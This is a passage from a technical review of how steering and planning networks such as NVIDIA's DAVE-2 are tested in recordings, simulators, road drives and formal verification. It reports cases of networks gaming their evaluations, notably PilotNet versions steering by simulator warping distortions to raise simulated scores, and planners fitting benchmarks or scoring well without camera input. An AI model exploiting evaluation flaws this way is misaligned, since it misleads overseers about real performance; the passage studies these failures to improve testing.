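Changing the test recordings helped most. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the expert's steering included deliberate disturbances, so that the recordings showed the car recovering. It reached 0.77 when the recordings also included images from cameras facing 30 degrees left and right, which resemble the views from a car that has strayed off course.

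Changing the formula helped less. Mean absolute error gave 0.61. Classifying the angles as left, straight or right and counting the mistakes gave 0.65. Adding up the errors over successive frames did no better than mean absolute error, even though lasting errors are the ones that push a car out of its lane. One likely reason is that the images still come from the expert's path, so the accumulated error does not show whether the network would steer back to that path.

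Codevilla and colleagues also tested whether these scores could be used to pick the best of a few versions of a network. In 12 comparisons, the version with the lowest mean squared error drove best six times. The version with the fewest images on which the error exceeded a tenth of the correct angle drove best ten times. Each network was tested on 25 routes, so some of these rankings could be due to chance, but the second score's advantage is consistent with the correlations.

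Haq and colleagues compared the two kinds of test scenario by scenario. They generated 90 scenarios in the PreScan simulator, varying 32 features of the road, weather, traffic and surroundings. A network passed the open-loop test if its mean error was below 2.5 degrees, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. Chauffeur, the network in the earlier example, was typical:

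| Network | Passed open-loop | Of these, failed closed-loop | Failed open-loop | Of these, failed closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 53 | 40 | 37 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 75 | 57 | 15 | 15 |
| Komanda | 66 | 53 | 24 | 23 |

Across the three networks, 150 of the 194 cases that passed in open loop failed in closed loop. Only two cases failed in open loop but passed in closed loop, and both were near the limits and on short roads.

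Part of this gap comes from the tolerance. The researchers reasoned that an error of 2.5 degrees would take a car one metre off centre in 2.7 seconds at 30 kilometres per hour, which is right for a car travelling in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course. But a car whose front wheels are 2.5 degrees off keeps turning, and by the drift formula it would be about 3.7 metres off centre after the same time. A stricter open-loop tolerance would therefore have caught more of the failures. It would not have made the method reliable, though, because the correlation between the two measurements, which doesn't depend on the tolerance, was below 0.5 for all three networks.

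Haq and colleagues then tried to learn when engineers could trust the open-loop result and skip the simulation. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, their best rule for predicting whether the open-loop test and the simulation would agree was right about 71% of the time. On curved roads, the two tests of Autumn disagreed in about 95% of cases.

### Good scores without a camera

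Newer end-to-end planners output a path, and many researchers have tested them on nuScenes, a set of about 1,000 recorded scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. The standard measure is the distance between the car's planned and recorded positions over the next three seconds. In 2023 two groups showed that a network can score very well without any images of the road.

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a small network called AD-MLP. Its input is 21 numbers that encode the car's recent positions, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a leading planner that uses cameras. AD-MLP had a slightly higher collision rate, 0.19% against 0.14%, but the difference is two or three cases among 4,819.

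The command is usually set to "left" or "right" if the recorded car moves more than two metres to that side in the next three seconds, so it gives the network some information about the path it has to predict. Without the command, AD-MLP's error rose to 0.35 metres, still slightly below VAD's.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past positions as well, because a human driver had produced them. They called the result Ego-MLP and used the same code to score it and two camera-based planners, VAD and UniAD. They also added a check for paths that cross the edge of the road.

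| Planner | Average distance from recorded path | Collisions | Paths crossing the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no camera | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, planning with the car's own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD without it | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD, planning with the car's own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
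| UniAD without it | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

On the two standard scores, Ego-MLP matches the camera-based planners. It does worse at avoiding the road edge, which requires knowing what lies ahead. The shortcut works because the car drives straight in 73.9% of nuScenes, and a car's current motion usually predicts the next three seconds well. When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its planned paths hardly got worse. When they gave it a false speed of 100 metres per second, however, it produced absurd paths.

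DAVE-2 cannot use this shortcut because it receives a single image and no speed. LeCun's team had kept successive frames out of DAVE for a similar reason. Developers of newer networks still have to deal with the shortcut. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) explains that a network that relies on its own speed brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. KE:SAI therefore trains the network to interpret camera images first and adds the speed later.

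The car's motion also helps to predict where open-loop errors will be large. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) used only the car's motion, the command and VAD's planned path to predict when that path would be more than two metres from the recorded one on average. Given one frame with such an error and one without, their predictor ranked the pair correctly 92.4% of the time. Anyone who proposes a new planner, score or monitor on nuScenes should therefore first show that it beats a method with no access to the images.

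### Better scores from recordings

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation (2024)* argues that open-loop testing is still meaningful despite these results. It attributes the problems to the choice of test data and scores, and considers the speed of open-loop tests an advantage for development.

An easy improvement is to report results separately for different situations. Codevilla and colleagues did this for three networks that had to choose between accelerating, braking, going left and going right in real dashboard videos. Overall accuracy ranged only from 78.0% to 83.3%, and all three networks were about 90% accurate on straight stretches, but accuracy in turns ranged from 32.4% to 50.7%.

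Another option is to check the path against the surroundings, as the road-edge check and the NavSim benchmark do. This detects a path that crosses the kerb even if its average distance from the recorded path is small. But changing how the path is scored does not by itself add images from a car that has strayed off course, and adding such images helped most in Codevilla's experiments.

Testing a network on several benchmarks makes it harder to tune it to the quirks of one. KE:SAI tested a single network, with the same weights, on six benchmarks, and notes that other fully open driving models either use one benchmark or need separately tuned weights for each.

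### What recorded tests are good for

Open-loop tests work well as a quick first screen if engineers use them only to identify failures. In the PreScan experiments, 74 of the 76 open-loop failures also failed in closed loop. Each simulation took up to half an hour, so skipping those 76 would have saved up to 38 hours of computing. The 194 open-loop passes would still have needed simulation.

They also help find gaps in the training data. When Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch with some of their foggy and rainy images, its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on other foggy images and from 0.13 to 0.07 on other rainy ones. The error on the original images also fell slightly. The same filters produced the new training and test images, so this is weak evidence about real fog, but it shows that fog was missing from the original data. In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks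 under Natural Variations*, Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) trained a classifier to pick out images for which added rain or fog would upset the steering. Its best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 78.9% on three steering networks. Engineers could use the images it picks out to decide where to record more driving.

Recordings are especially useful for comparing versions of the same network, because every version gets the same images. In simulation, a small change in steering changes the images that follow, which makes it harder to trace a difference to its source. With recordings, engineers can find and inspect the frames on which the new version's output differs. The comparison should also cover the surrounding software. When Haq and colleagues ran the published Chauffeur network without retraining it, its root mean square error on the Udacity test images was 0.092 instead of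 the reported 0.058. They attributed the discrepancy to different versions of Python and its libraries.

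## Testing the network in simulation and on the road

Because recordings cannot show whether a network corrects its own errors, NVIDIA's team also tested DAVE-2 in closed loop, first in a simulator and then on public roads with a safety driver.

### A simulator made from recorded video

Bojarski and colleagues on the DAVE-2 team built their simulator from video of human driving, so they did not have to imitate glare, patched asphalt and camera noise, as a simulator that draws its own roads must. Someone first marked the lane centre in every frame by hand, since the human driver was not always in the middle. The simulator passed the first frame to the network, which returned a steering command. A mathematical model of the car's motion used this command and the human's recorded one to calculate the car's next position. The simulator then warped the next frame to approximate the view from that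 position, using the same flat-ground method that had produced the shifted training images. It passed this frame to the network, and the cycle repeated.

Whenever the simulated car was more than one metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted a virtual intervention and put the car back in the centre. The test routes covered about 100 miles and three hours of driving in Monmouth County, New Jersey, on highways, local roads and residential streets.

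The team summed up each test as a percentage called autonomy. They assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, enough for a person to take over, re-centre the car and restart the system. With N interventions in T seconds,

autonomy = (1 − 6N / T) × 100%

Ten interventions in 600 seconds would use up 60 seconds, which gives an autonomy of 90%.

This score deducts the same six seconds for drifting onto the shoulder as for steering into oncoming traffic. It also barely separates good networks from very good ones, because one intervention an hour gives 99.83% and one every ten hours gives 99.98%.

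### From 10 kilometres to 500

After a network did well in the simulator, the team tested it in the car. They measured autonomy directly, as the share of time the network steered, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. On a typical drive from their office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, the network steered about 98% of the time. If each takeover lasted six seconds, there would be one every five minutes. The car also drove 10 miles (16 km) on the Garden State Parkway, a divided highway, without an intervention. In these early road tests, the network controlled only the steering, while adaptive cruise control set the speed.

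The team later used the mean distance between failures (MDBF), a measure that does not flatten out. It is the distance driven divided by the number of failures. On the road, a failure is a takeover the safety driver must make to avoid danger. In the 2020 simulator, it is a wheel touching a lane boundary. The road and simulated MDBF can differ widely, and the team's chart of progress over the years shows only the simulated MDBF.

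Early PilotNet could steer for about 10 km on average in the centre lane of the Parkway. According to Bojarski and colleagues, the best 2020 version averaged about 500 km on highways, using a single camera and no lidar, radar or maps. This average excludes places where highways split or merge. On a trip of about 1,300 km from Holmdel to North Carolina and back, partly at night and in heavy rain, it needed one highway intervention.

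A demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017 showed how much such results can depend on conditions. The team had trained the network on recordings made on the closed demonstration course during an unusually rainy spell. When the sun came out, the car drove worse, and when the organisers changed the fences and banners around the course, it failed to stay in its lane. Retraining with the new lighting and surroundings fixed both problems, and the car then carried hundreds of passengers. A low failure rate accurately measured in the rain would not have predicted how the car drove on the same course a few days later.

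### The network that followed the distortions

Until 2019, better results in the simulator had coincided with better driving on the road, and the team had come to rely on the simulator. The version they used by then, the Augmented Resimulator, still warped recorded video on the assumption that the ground is flat. It could not change the time of day or take an exit that the human driver had passed, but it could replay the exact scene of a real failure.

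In mid-2019 the team had more training data and was adjusting the network's structure and its data sampling. The simulated MDBF kept rising, but the car became less stable on the road.

The first clue came from videos of the human driver changing lanes, which had been included in the simulator's test set by mistake. Networks trained only to stay in their lane performed these lane changes perfectly. Nothing on the road indicated a lane change, so the networks had to be getting the human driver's path from somewhere else.

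The networks were steering by the distortion from image warping, which makes lamp posts and other upright objects lean more the further the simulated car is from the recording car's position. The training images had the same distortion, and their steering labels led back to the human driver's path, where it disappears. A network could therefore learn to steer in whichever direction makes the lamp posts look upright. In the simulator, this rule keeps the car on the human's path, which is usually near the middle of the lane, so the network scores well. The rule doesn't help on a real road, because the camera images there don't have this distortion.

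The team had unintentionally selected for this behaviour, because they kept changes that raised the simulated MDBF and exploiting the distortions raised it. Removing lamp posts from the images would not have been enough, since networks also learned the behaviour from synthetic images of a completely flat world, apparently by using pixel-level traces that people cannot see.

To measure the problem, the engineers drove the same stretch of the Parkway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right edge. They then ran a network in the simulator on each recording. A network that steers by the road should take the same position in the lane both times, while one that steers by the distortions will drift towards the human driver's side. Let y_L and y_R be the simulated car's average offsets from the lane centre on the left-hand and right-hand recordings, with left positive, and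 let h_L and h_R be the human driver's offsets. If ȳ is the average of y_L and y_R, the score for "model affinity to perturbation artifacts", or MAPA, is

MAPA = ½ × |(y_L − ȳ) / h_L + (y_R − ȳ) / h_R| × 100%

Suppose the human drove one metre left of centre on one recording and one metre right on another, and the network drove 0.5 metres left on the first and 0.5 metres right on the second. The average ȳ is zero, and the score is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) × 100% = 50%, meaning that the network went half of the way towards the human's path. Subtracting ȳ removes any constant bias, so a network that drives 0.8 metres left on the first recording and 0.2 metres right on the second also scores 50%. A network that drives 0.3 metres left on both scores 0%, so a score of zero does not mean that the network drives well.

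Networks trained on the human driver's path and tuned for a high simulated MDBF often scored above 50%. Changing the training labels from the human's path to the lane centre reduced scores to below 5%. Human drivers typically wander about 20 centimetres from the centre, so with the new labels an undistorted image no longer reliably indicated where the network should steer. Bojarski and colleagues describe the new networks' road driving as excellent but give no figure.

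The simulator did not reveal the shortcut because it used the same image warping as the training process. The two-recording test detects this shortcut, but a network could rely on another flaw that training and simulation share. The team discovered the first shortcut only because they were also driving on real roads.

### What a given mileage proves

Road tests have no rendering errors, but they produce few failures to count. If failures occur independently at a constant average rate, with a mean distance m between them, the chance of driving a distance d without a failure is e^(−d/m). The smallest m that a failure-free test supports at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%. This gives d/m ≈ 3.0, so the test shows only that the mean distance between failures is at least about a third of the distance driven.

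For the 16 km drive on the Parkway, the result is about 5 km. A network with a true mean of 10 km between takeovers, the figure for early PilotNet, would complete a drive of that length without a takeover one time in five.

If the mean distance between failures is m, the chance of at most one failure over a distance d is e^(−d/m) × (1 + d/m). This equals 5% when d/m is 4.74, so the 1,300 km trip, with its one failure, supports a mean distance above about 270 km. The result is consistent with the reported average of 500 km, which implies an expected 2.6 takeovers on a trip of that length and a 27% chance of one or none.

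Deaths are far rarer than takeovers. US drivers have roughly one fatality per 100 million miles, so by the same calculation a car would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. Showing that it is slightly better takes many more miles, because chance shifts a count of N deaths by about √N. A 20% improvement stands out from this variation only over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 68 deaths, which is nearly 7 billion miles. A 5% improvement takes over 100 billion. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimated that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. They concluded that existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, so test driving alone could not demonstrate reliability before cars went on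 sale.

Fleets have since driven enough miles to reach the lower end of that range. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), its robotaxis now drive millions of miles each week. Even 200 million miles without a death would support only a claim of fewer than one death per 67 million miles. The mileage is much stronger evidence about minor crashes, which are far more frequent. But Waymo drove most of these miles while operating its service, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could prove before release. The evidence does not carry over to a network like DAVE-2, because Waymo's cars also use lidar, radar and detailed maps, and a separate system checks every path before the car follows it.

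A message on an engineering mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody puts a car on the road without earlier evidence of its safety, so the writer and colleagues prefer to ask how much the driving adds to that evidence. Suppose a car has either one fatal failure per 300 million miles or one per 30 million. After 30 million miles without a death, engineers who were initially 90% confident in the better figure can be 96% confident, while those who started at 50% reach only 71%. The writer accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the answer depends heavily on the initial confidence.

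All these calculations also assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. A retrained network is a different system, so the miles its predecessor drove count as evidence only to the extent that someone can argue the two behave alike.

### Comparing simulated and physical cars

Researchers can compare simulation with reality directly by driving the same course in both. Doing this with full-size cars is expensive and dangerous, so most experiments with DAVE-2 use the Donkey Car, a toy-sized electric car with a camera and a matching simulator.

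In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) drove a 1:16-scale car around an 11-metre indoor track and reproduced the track in a simulator. They trained DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch separately for each environment, and every network completed 50 laps without leaving the track. The steering angles had statistically indistinguishable distributions in simulation and reality, but the car's positions on the track differed, so comparing steering angles alone would have made the simulator look accurate. The physical car took rougher paths with more frequent corrections, although for DAVE-2 the difference in position was small.

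The researchers then corrupted the camera images while the cars were driving, using 19 effects such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. DAVE-2 failed in 57 of the 95 simulated tests and 66 of the 95 physical ones. Changes in brightness, contrast or colour saturation caused more failures in reality (14 of 15 tests) than in simulation (8 of 15), while fog, snow and other weather effects caused more in simulation (19 of 20) than in reality (16 of 20). Across all three networks, the outcome was equally severe in 58% of the 285 pairs of tests, worse in reality in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%.

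Patterns designed to push the steering to one side transferred less well from simulation to physical tests. They made Chauffeur fail 8 of 12 simulated tests but none of the physical ones. The researchers think that noise in real images disrupts such patterns. Simulation therefore exaggerated the danger from these patterns and understated another danger, so no single safety margin would correct both errors.

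Simulation can still help to decide which physical tests to run. Of 86 tests that the networks passed in simulation, 25 failed in reality. For each test, the researchers measured how much the network's output varied when they switched off some of its units at random. Physically repeating only the tests with above-median variation would have halved the number of physical tests and caught 21 of the 25 failures.

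In these experiments, each simulated network had trained on simulated images. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) instead tested one DAVE-2 network, trained on real images, in four ways: a physical test, a full simulation, a drive in the physical car with simulated images fed to the network, and mixed reality, which inserts virtual objects into real camera images. The table gives the number of failed runs.

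| Course | Physical test | Full simulation | Physical car, simulated images | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar room, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Familiar room, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |

The simulation predicted failures where the physical car succeeded and successes where it failed. Using a physical car with simulated images did not help on the course with the difficult bend, so the main problem was the images rather than the car's motion. The simulator also modelled the motion poorly, making the turning radius for left turns 45% too small. The network may have failed at the bend partly because it had not seen simulated images before. There were few runs, but their results were consistent. Mixed reality matched every outcome in the table,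 but it requires the physical car and the actual room, so it only avoids the need for real obstacles and the damage from hitting them.

A cheaper approach is to combine simulators. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) generated thousands of roads and drove each in two simulators, Udacity and BeamNG, which model a car's physics differently. They multiplied the two failure probabilities to predict failures in a third simulator, the digital copy of the Donkey Car. For DAVE-2, the combined prediction correlated at 0.71 with the third simulator's results, compared with 0.65 for BeamNG alone and 0.58 for Udacity alone. When another network was used to make the images look more realistic, the combined correlation fell to 0.46, which was still higher than for either simulator alone with the same kind of images.

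The target in this study was a simulation, so the correlations do not measure agreement with a physical car. Multiplying the probabilities discards any failure that appears in only one simulator, since 1 × 0 = 0. That makes sense for a team that has little time for physical tests and wants to avoid false leads. An assessor looking for hazards would do better to follow up failures that appear in either simulator.

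### What current simulators measure

The 2019 distortions came from treating the world as flat. Newer simulators reconstruct recorded scenes in three dimensions with neural networks and render the view from wherever the car goes. HUGSIM, Odyssey and NVIDIA's AlpaSim all work this way. *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026), from the researchers behind the Donkey Car comparisons, is developing the same approach.

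Bench2Drive is built on CARLA, which renders its scenes with a game engine. Traffic in Bench2Drive reacts to the car under test, and the benchmark reports a driving score and a success rate (*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). This makes it suitable for testing interaction and errors that build up over a long drive. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) excluded CARLA benchmarks from their tests in *LaWanle* because a network can adapt too closely to game-engine images and a small number of scripted scenes.

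AlpaSim's images are more realistic, but in the version used for a 2026 competition the other road users repeat what they did in the recording. According to *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays four metres or more from the route. Otherwise the score is its progress relative to the human driver's, divided by 0.8 and capped at 1. Traffic lights do not affect the score. A car that stops correctly but sets off late may be hit by a replayed car behind it, which in reality would have waited. Waymo says it no longer relies on replayed recordings because the traffic in them does not react to what the car does.

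Two groups of results from November 2026 show that a good score on single plans is a poor predictor of how well a network drives. NavSim's second version scores planned paths without making the network continue driving after its own mistakes. *Lao Siji* reports the AlpaSim scores below, averaged over 433 scenes, and *LaWanle* reports the share of turns at junctions that each network completed.

| Network | NavSim score | AlpaSim score | Turns, AlpaSim | Turns, Odyssey | Turns, HUGSIM |
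|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 0.349 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 0.185 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 54% | 41% | 51% |

Ranking the networks by NavSim score gives the exact reverse of ranking them by turns completed in AlpaSim. Even on NavSim's turns alone, their plans succeeded 86 to 95% of the time. Replays of the human drives passed 88 to 100% of the closed-loop turns, so impossible tests cannot explain most of the failures.

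The AlpaSim results also reflect familiarity with the simulator. KE:SAI's py123d_garage, which had by far the highest score, was the only one of the four networks trained in AlpaSim's scenes, and it was given points along the recorded route as input. *LaWanle* found the same pattern across three benchmarks. Five networks passed an average of 64% of turns on the benchmark where their developers had trained them or reported results, compared with 36% on the other two benchmarks. As in 2019, part of a high score may come from fitting the simulator.

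Small heading errors seem to cause many of the failed turns. On HUGSIM, the researchers started each turn from eight slightly different positions, headings or speeds, and the same network often passed from one start and failed from another. Rotating the car by four degrees at the junction entry, towards whichever side the network handled worse, made three networks fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. Moving it sideways by five centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. Correcting the planned path by the car's heading error, typically less than two degrees, fixed 36 of 71 failed turns, while the same correction in a random direction fixed three. Late turn commands, inaccurate routes and rendering errors did not explain the failures. Heading errors had also made NVIDIA's small Husky robot drift off its path on a much easier course.

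*Lao Siji* shows that closed-loop training can help a great deal. It starts from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance network that keeps its lane and follows the car ahead but cannot turn at junctions. Retraining 5% of the network's parameters, partly on situations it had reached by its own driving, raised its AlpaSim score from 0.377 to 0.907.

But that score is for the whole system, which includes a hand-written rule that limits the speed according to the network's estimate of the vehicle ahead. Without the rule, the number of scenes with a front collision caused by the car rose from 15 to 76. The developers also used the same 433 scenes to choose their training method, much as NVIDIA's engineers had tuned PilotNet to their simulator. On HUGSIM, which they used for neither training nor selection, the system scored 0.460, about the same as WA-JEPA (0.461) and py123d_garage (0.457).

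## Proving limits on the steering output

A drive tests a steering network only on the images that come up during that drive. A mathematical proof can cover every image in a stated set, including images that no camera has ever taken. If f is the network, X the set of images, and a and b the limits on the steering, the proof establishes that

a ≤ f(x) ≤ b for every image x in X

For example, X may contain every image that differs from one recorded frame by at most two brightness steps in each pixel, and the limits may be ten degrees to either side of the human driver's steering angle. Researchers call this a robustness property. A program called a verifier tries to prove the property. If it fails, it may find a counterexample, an image in X whose steering output breaks the limits. It may also stop without an answer because its calculation was too imprecise or took too long.

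### Bounding a very small network

Most verifiers use bound propagation, which calculates, layer by layer, a range that the network's values cannot leave. This range may be wider than the true one but never narrower, so if the range for the steering output fits within the limits, the property holds.

Consider a network with one input, x, which represents a change in brightness from −1 (the darkest allowed) to 1 (the brightest). It has two hidden units of the usual type, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which passes on a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero:

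p = ReLU(x + 1)

q = ReLU(x)

steering = p − 2q

Suppose the steering must stay between −1.5 and 1.5 degrees. The crudest calculation bounds each unit separately. Since x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so does p. Since x lies between −1 and 1, q lies between 0 and 1. The steering is then at least 0 − 2 × 1 = −2 and at most 2 − 0 = 2, which is too wide a range to prove the limit. The range is this wide because the calculation ignores that both units depend on the same x. Neither extreme can occur. The lower one, for example, would need x = −1 to make p = 0 and x = 1 to make q = 1.

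A better calculation keeps the formulas in terms of x. The value x + 1 is never negative, so p is exactly x + 1. The graph of q bends at x = 0, so the verifier encloses it between the straight lines q = 0 and q = (x + 1)/2. The steering is then at least (x + 1) − (x + 1) = 0 and at most x + 1, which can reach 2. The lower limit is now exact, but the upper one is still too high.

Branch-and-bound removes the remaining slack by splitting the problem at the bend. If x is negative, q is 0 and the steering is x + 1, which lies between 0 and 1. If x is positive, q equals x and the steering is 1 − x, which also lies between 0 and 1. Together the two cases cover every allowed x, so the steering never leaves the range from 0 to 1, and the property holds. (The lower line q ≥ x/2 would have given this answer without a split, but in a large network some slack usually remains whichever lines the verifier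 uses.)

Splitting takes a lot of computation because every unit whose input range includes zero can double the number of cases. Twenty such units can produce about a million cases, and forty about a trillion. A larger set of images creates more of these units. Depth also adds computation, since slack from early layers grows as it passes through later ones. Neurify, the verifier presented in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), therefore splits the units with the most influence on the output first. When its solver finds a possible counterexample, Neurify runs the real network on that image to check whether it fails.

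In principle, a steering network is easier to check than a classifier. It has one output, so the verifier only has to find the lowest and highest values of that output, whereas for a classifier it must compare the right label's score with every other label's. Deciding which limits to set and which images to include is harder.

Many verification tools are designed for classifiers. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, trained a network with about 234,000 parameters to find the centre of a Lego track for a small robot car. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, needed modification to handle regression. Of four others, two did not support the network's layers, one crashed and one returned "unknown". Another tool bounded the predicted track centre between pixels 9 and 107 of a 112-pixel-wide image when the normalised pixel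 values changed by up to 0.001. With changes of up to 0.01, the range covered the whole image. The researchers took this as evidence that the network was sensitive to small changes, but the ranges could also be wide because the tool's bounds were loose.

### Proofs about DAVE-2

Wang and colleagues used Neurify to check a reduced version of DAVE-2 with 10,276 ReLUs and two convolutional layers instead of five. For ten random images from the Udacity recordings, they tested whether the steering would stay within 30 degrees of its original value, allowing an hour for each check. When every pixel could change independently by one brightness step, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, Neurify proved that it would for five images and ran out of time on the other five. At two steps, it proved this for one image and found counterexamples for two. At eight steps, it found a counterexample for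 every image.

Eight steps are hard to see, but this is less alarming than it looks because a counterexample needs a particular pattern of changes across 30,000 input values, which random camera noise is very unlikely to produce. Such patterns also lost much of their effect when researchers moved them from simulation to a physical toy car.

In *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to verify a full-size copy of DAVE-2 with 82,669 neurons. They chose ten images, allowed each pixel to change by at most two steps, and required the steering to stay within ten degrees of the human driver's angle. The verifier, Neurify, took an average of 5.6 hours per image and returned "unknown" for all ten. It crashed on some images, so these figures are the best of up to five attempts.

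The researchers then removed layers from the network and trained each smaller version to reproduce the original's outputs. The table shows some of the results, including the mean squared difference between each smaller network's outputs and the original's.

| Layers removed | Neurons | Difference from original | Properties proved | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82,669 | 0 | 0 of 10 | 5.6 hours on average |
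| 2 fully connected | 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 of 10 | Just under 3 hours |
| 2 convolutional | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 of 10 | Under 3 hours, with one timeout |
| 4 convolutional | 56,621 | 0.008 | 10 of 10 | Less than 3 hours |
| All but one computing layer | 11 | 0.062 | 10 of 10 | Seconds |

A version with the same layers as Neurify's reduced network took about 41 minutes per property, and all ten held.

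Removing two fully connected layers eliminated only 1.5% of the neurons but changed ten results from unknown to proven, so depth seems to matter more than the number of neurons. Ghalan and colleagues found the same in their own steering networks, where deeper networks had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as those of shallower networks with the same number of neurons.

The proofs apply to the smaller networks, not to the original, so to benefit from them engineers would have to put a smaller network in the car and repeat the driving tests with it. A robustness proof can also mean little on its own. The 11-neuron network in the last row of the table passed all ten checks although it reproduced the original poorly.

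### What ten degrees means on the road

Shriver and colleagues describe the labels as positions of the steering wheel. In a car with a steering ratio of 15 to 1, ten degrees at the steering wheel turn the front wheels by 0.67 degrees. With a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, the curvature is tan(0.67°) / 2.8, or about 0.0042 per metre. If the error lasts for 20 metres, the drift formula gives

0.0042 × 20² / 2 ≈ 0.8 metres

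At 72 kilometres per hour this takes one second and is enough to put a typical car's wheels on the lane line. Neurify's 30-degree tolerance would allow about 2.5 metres, which would put the car well into the next lane. A network can therefore satisfy either property on every image and still steer the car out of its lane.

Ghalan and colleagues worked in the other direction, deriving the limit on steering error from the space in the lane. Their simulated car had 0.67 metres to spare on each side and drove at 20 miles per hour. They assumed that a steering error would last 1.85 seconds, which gives a limit of 0.84 degrees at the front wheels. The limit is inversely proportional to the square of the speed and the square of the duration, so at 40 miles per hour it would fall to 0.21 degrees. The 1.85 seconds came from simulated laps in which the car had begun to leave its lane, so the limit holds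 only if the network corrects its errors about as quickly as it did in those laps.

A tolerance can also be based on how much the labels vary. Cheng (2019), in *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, found that when someone marks the lane centre twice on the same 1,280-pixel-wide image, the two marks are often 10 pixels apart. He suggested treating any output within the tolerance as correct, and writing the tolerance into the contract between carmaker and supplier. He also used it to train a network that locates the lane centre. For each training image, the method calculates bounds on the output when the values in a late layer vary slightly, and penalises any part of that range outside the tolerance. If the penalty reached zero, the output would provably stay within the tolerance for every input that produced nearly the same values in that layer. In practice the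 penalty never reached zero, so the method did not provide the full guarantee, though it made some networks harder to mislead.

### Light and camera position

Pixel noise is convenient to analyze because each pixel has its own simple range, but real changes usually affect many pixels together. In Neurify's experiments, letting each pixel change independently by up to ten steps produced a counterexample for each of the ten images. When the whole image became brighter or darker by up to ten steps, all ten properties held. Each pixel had the same limits in both tests, but the brightness test had one unknown number instead of 30,000. With brightness changes of up to 100 steps, Neurify found seven counterexamples and one proof, and the other two checks ran out of time.

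Camera movement is harder to describe than pixel noise because every pixel moves. A range of pixel noise wide enough to include a rotated view would also include countless images that no camera could take, and the resulting bounds on steering would be too loose to prove anything. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) calculated the curve that each pixel's value follows as the camera turns or shifts. They enclosed each curve between straight-line segments and passed the result to a verifier.

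The verifier could not prove a single answer from any of the traffic-sign classifiers tested for rotations of up to five degrees or shifts of up to one metre, although 178 checks ran out of time and remain undecided. For a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible, the verifier could prove the classifier's answer for 16% of images when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres, and for 1% when it rotated by up to one degree.

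For shifts, the method assumes a flat scene such as a sign or road surface, much like the image warping used to train DAVE-2. It doesn't need this assumption when the camera only rotates, which is useful because small heading errors caused many of the failed turns in simulation. But unlike a classifier, a steering network should change its output when the camera rotates. A stop sign is still a stop sign when the camera turns two degrees to the left, but a car that points two degrees too far left should steer right. The limits a and b would therefore have to change with the camera angle, and someone would have to specify how they change.

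### Image sets from a generative model

Many changes to an image, such as a bend becoming sharper, have no simple formula. A generative model can learn to produce such images from a few numbers, which then define the set of images. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a variational autoencoder on images from the CARLA simulator. Its encoder compresses an 80-by-64-pixel image into eight numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the image from them. They attached the decoder to the front of a steering network, so the combined network turned eight numbers into a steering command. They then marked regions of the eight-number space that corresponded to left turns, right turns and narrower ranges of steering.

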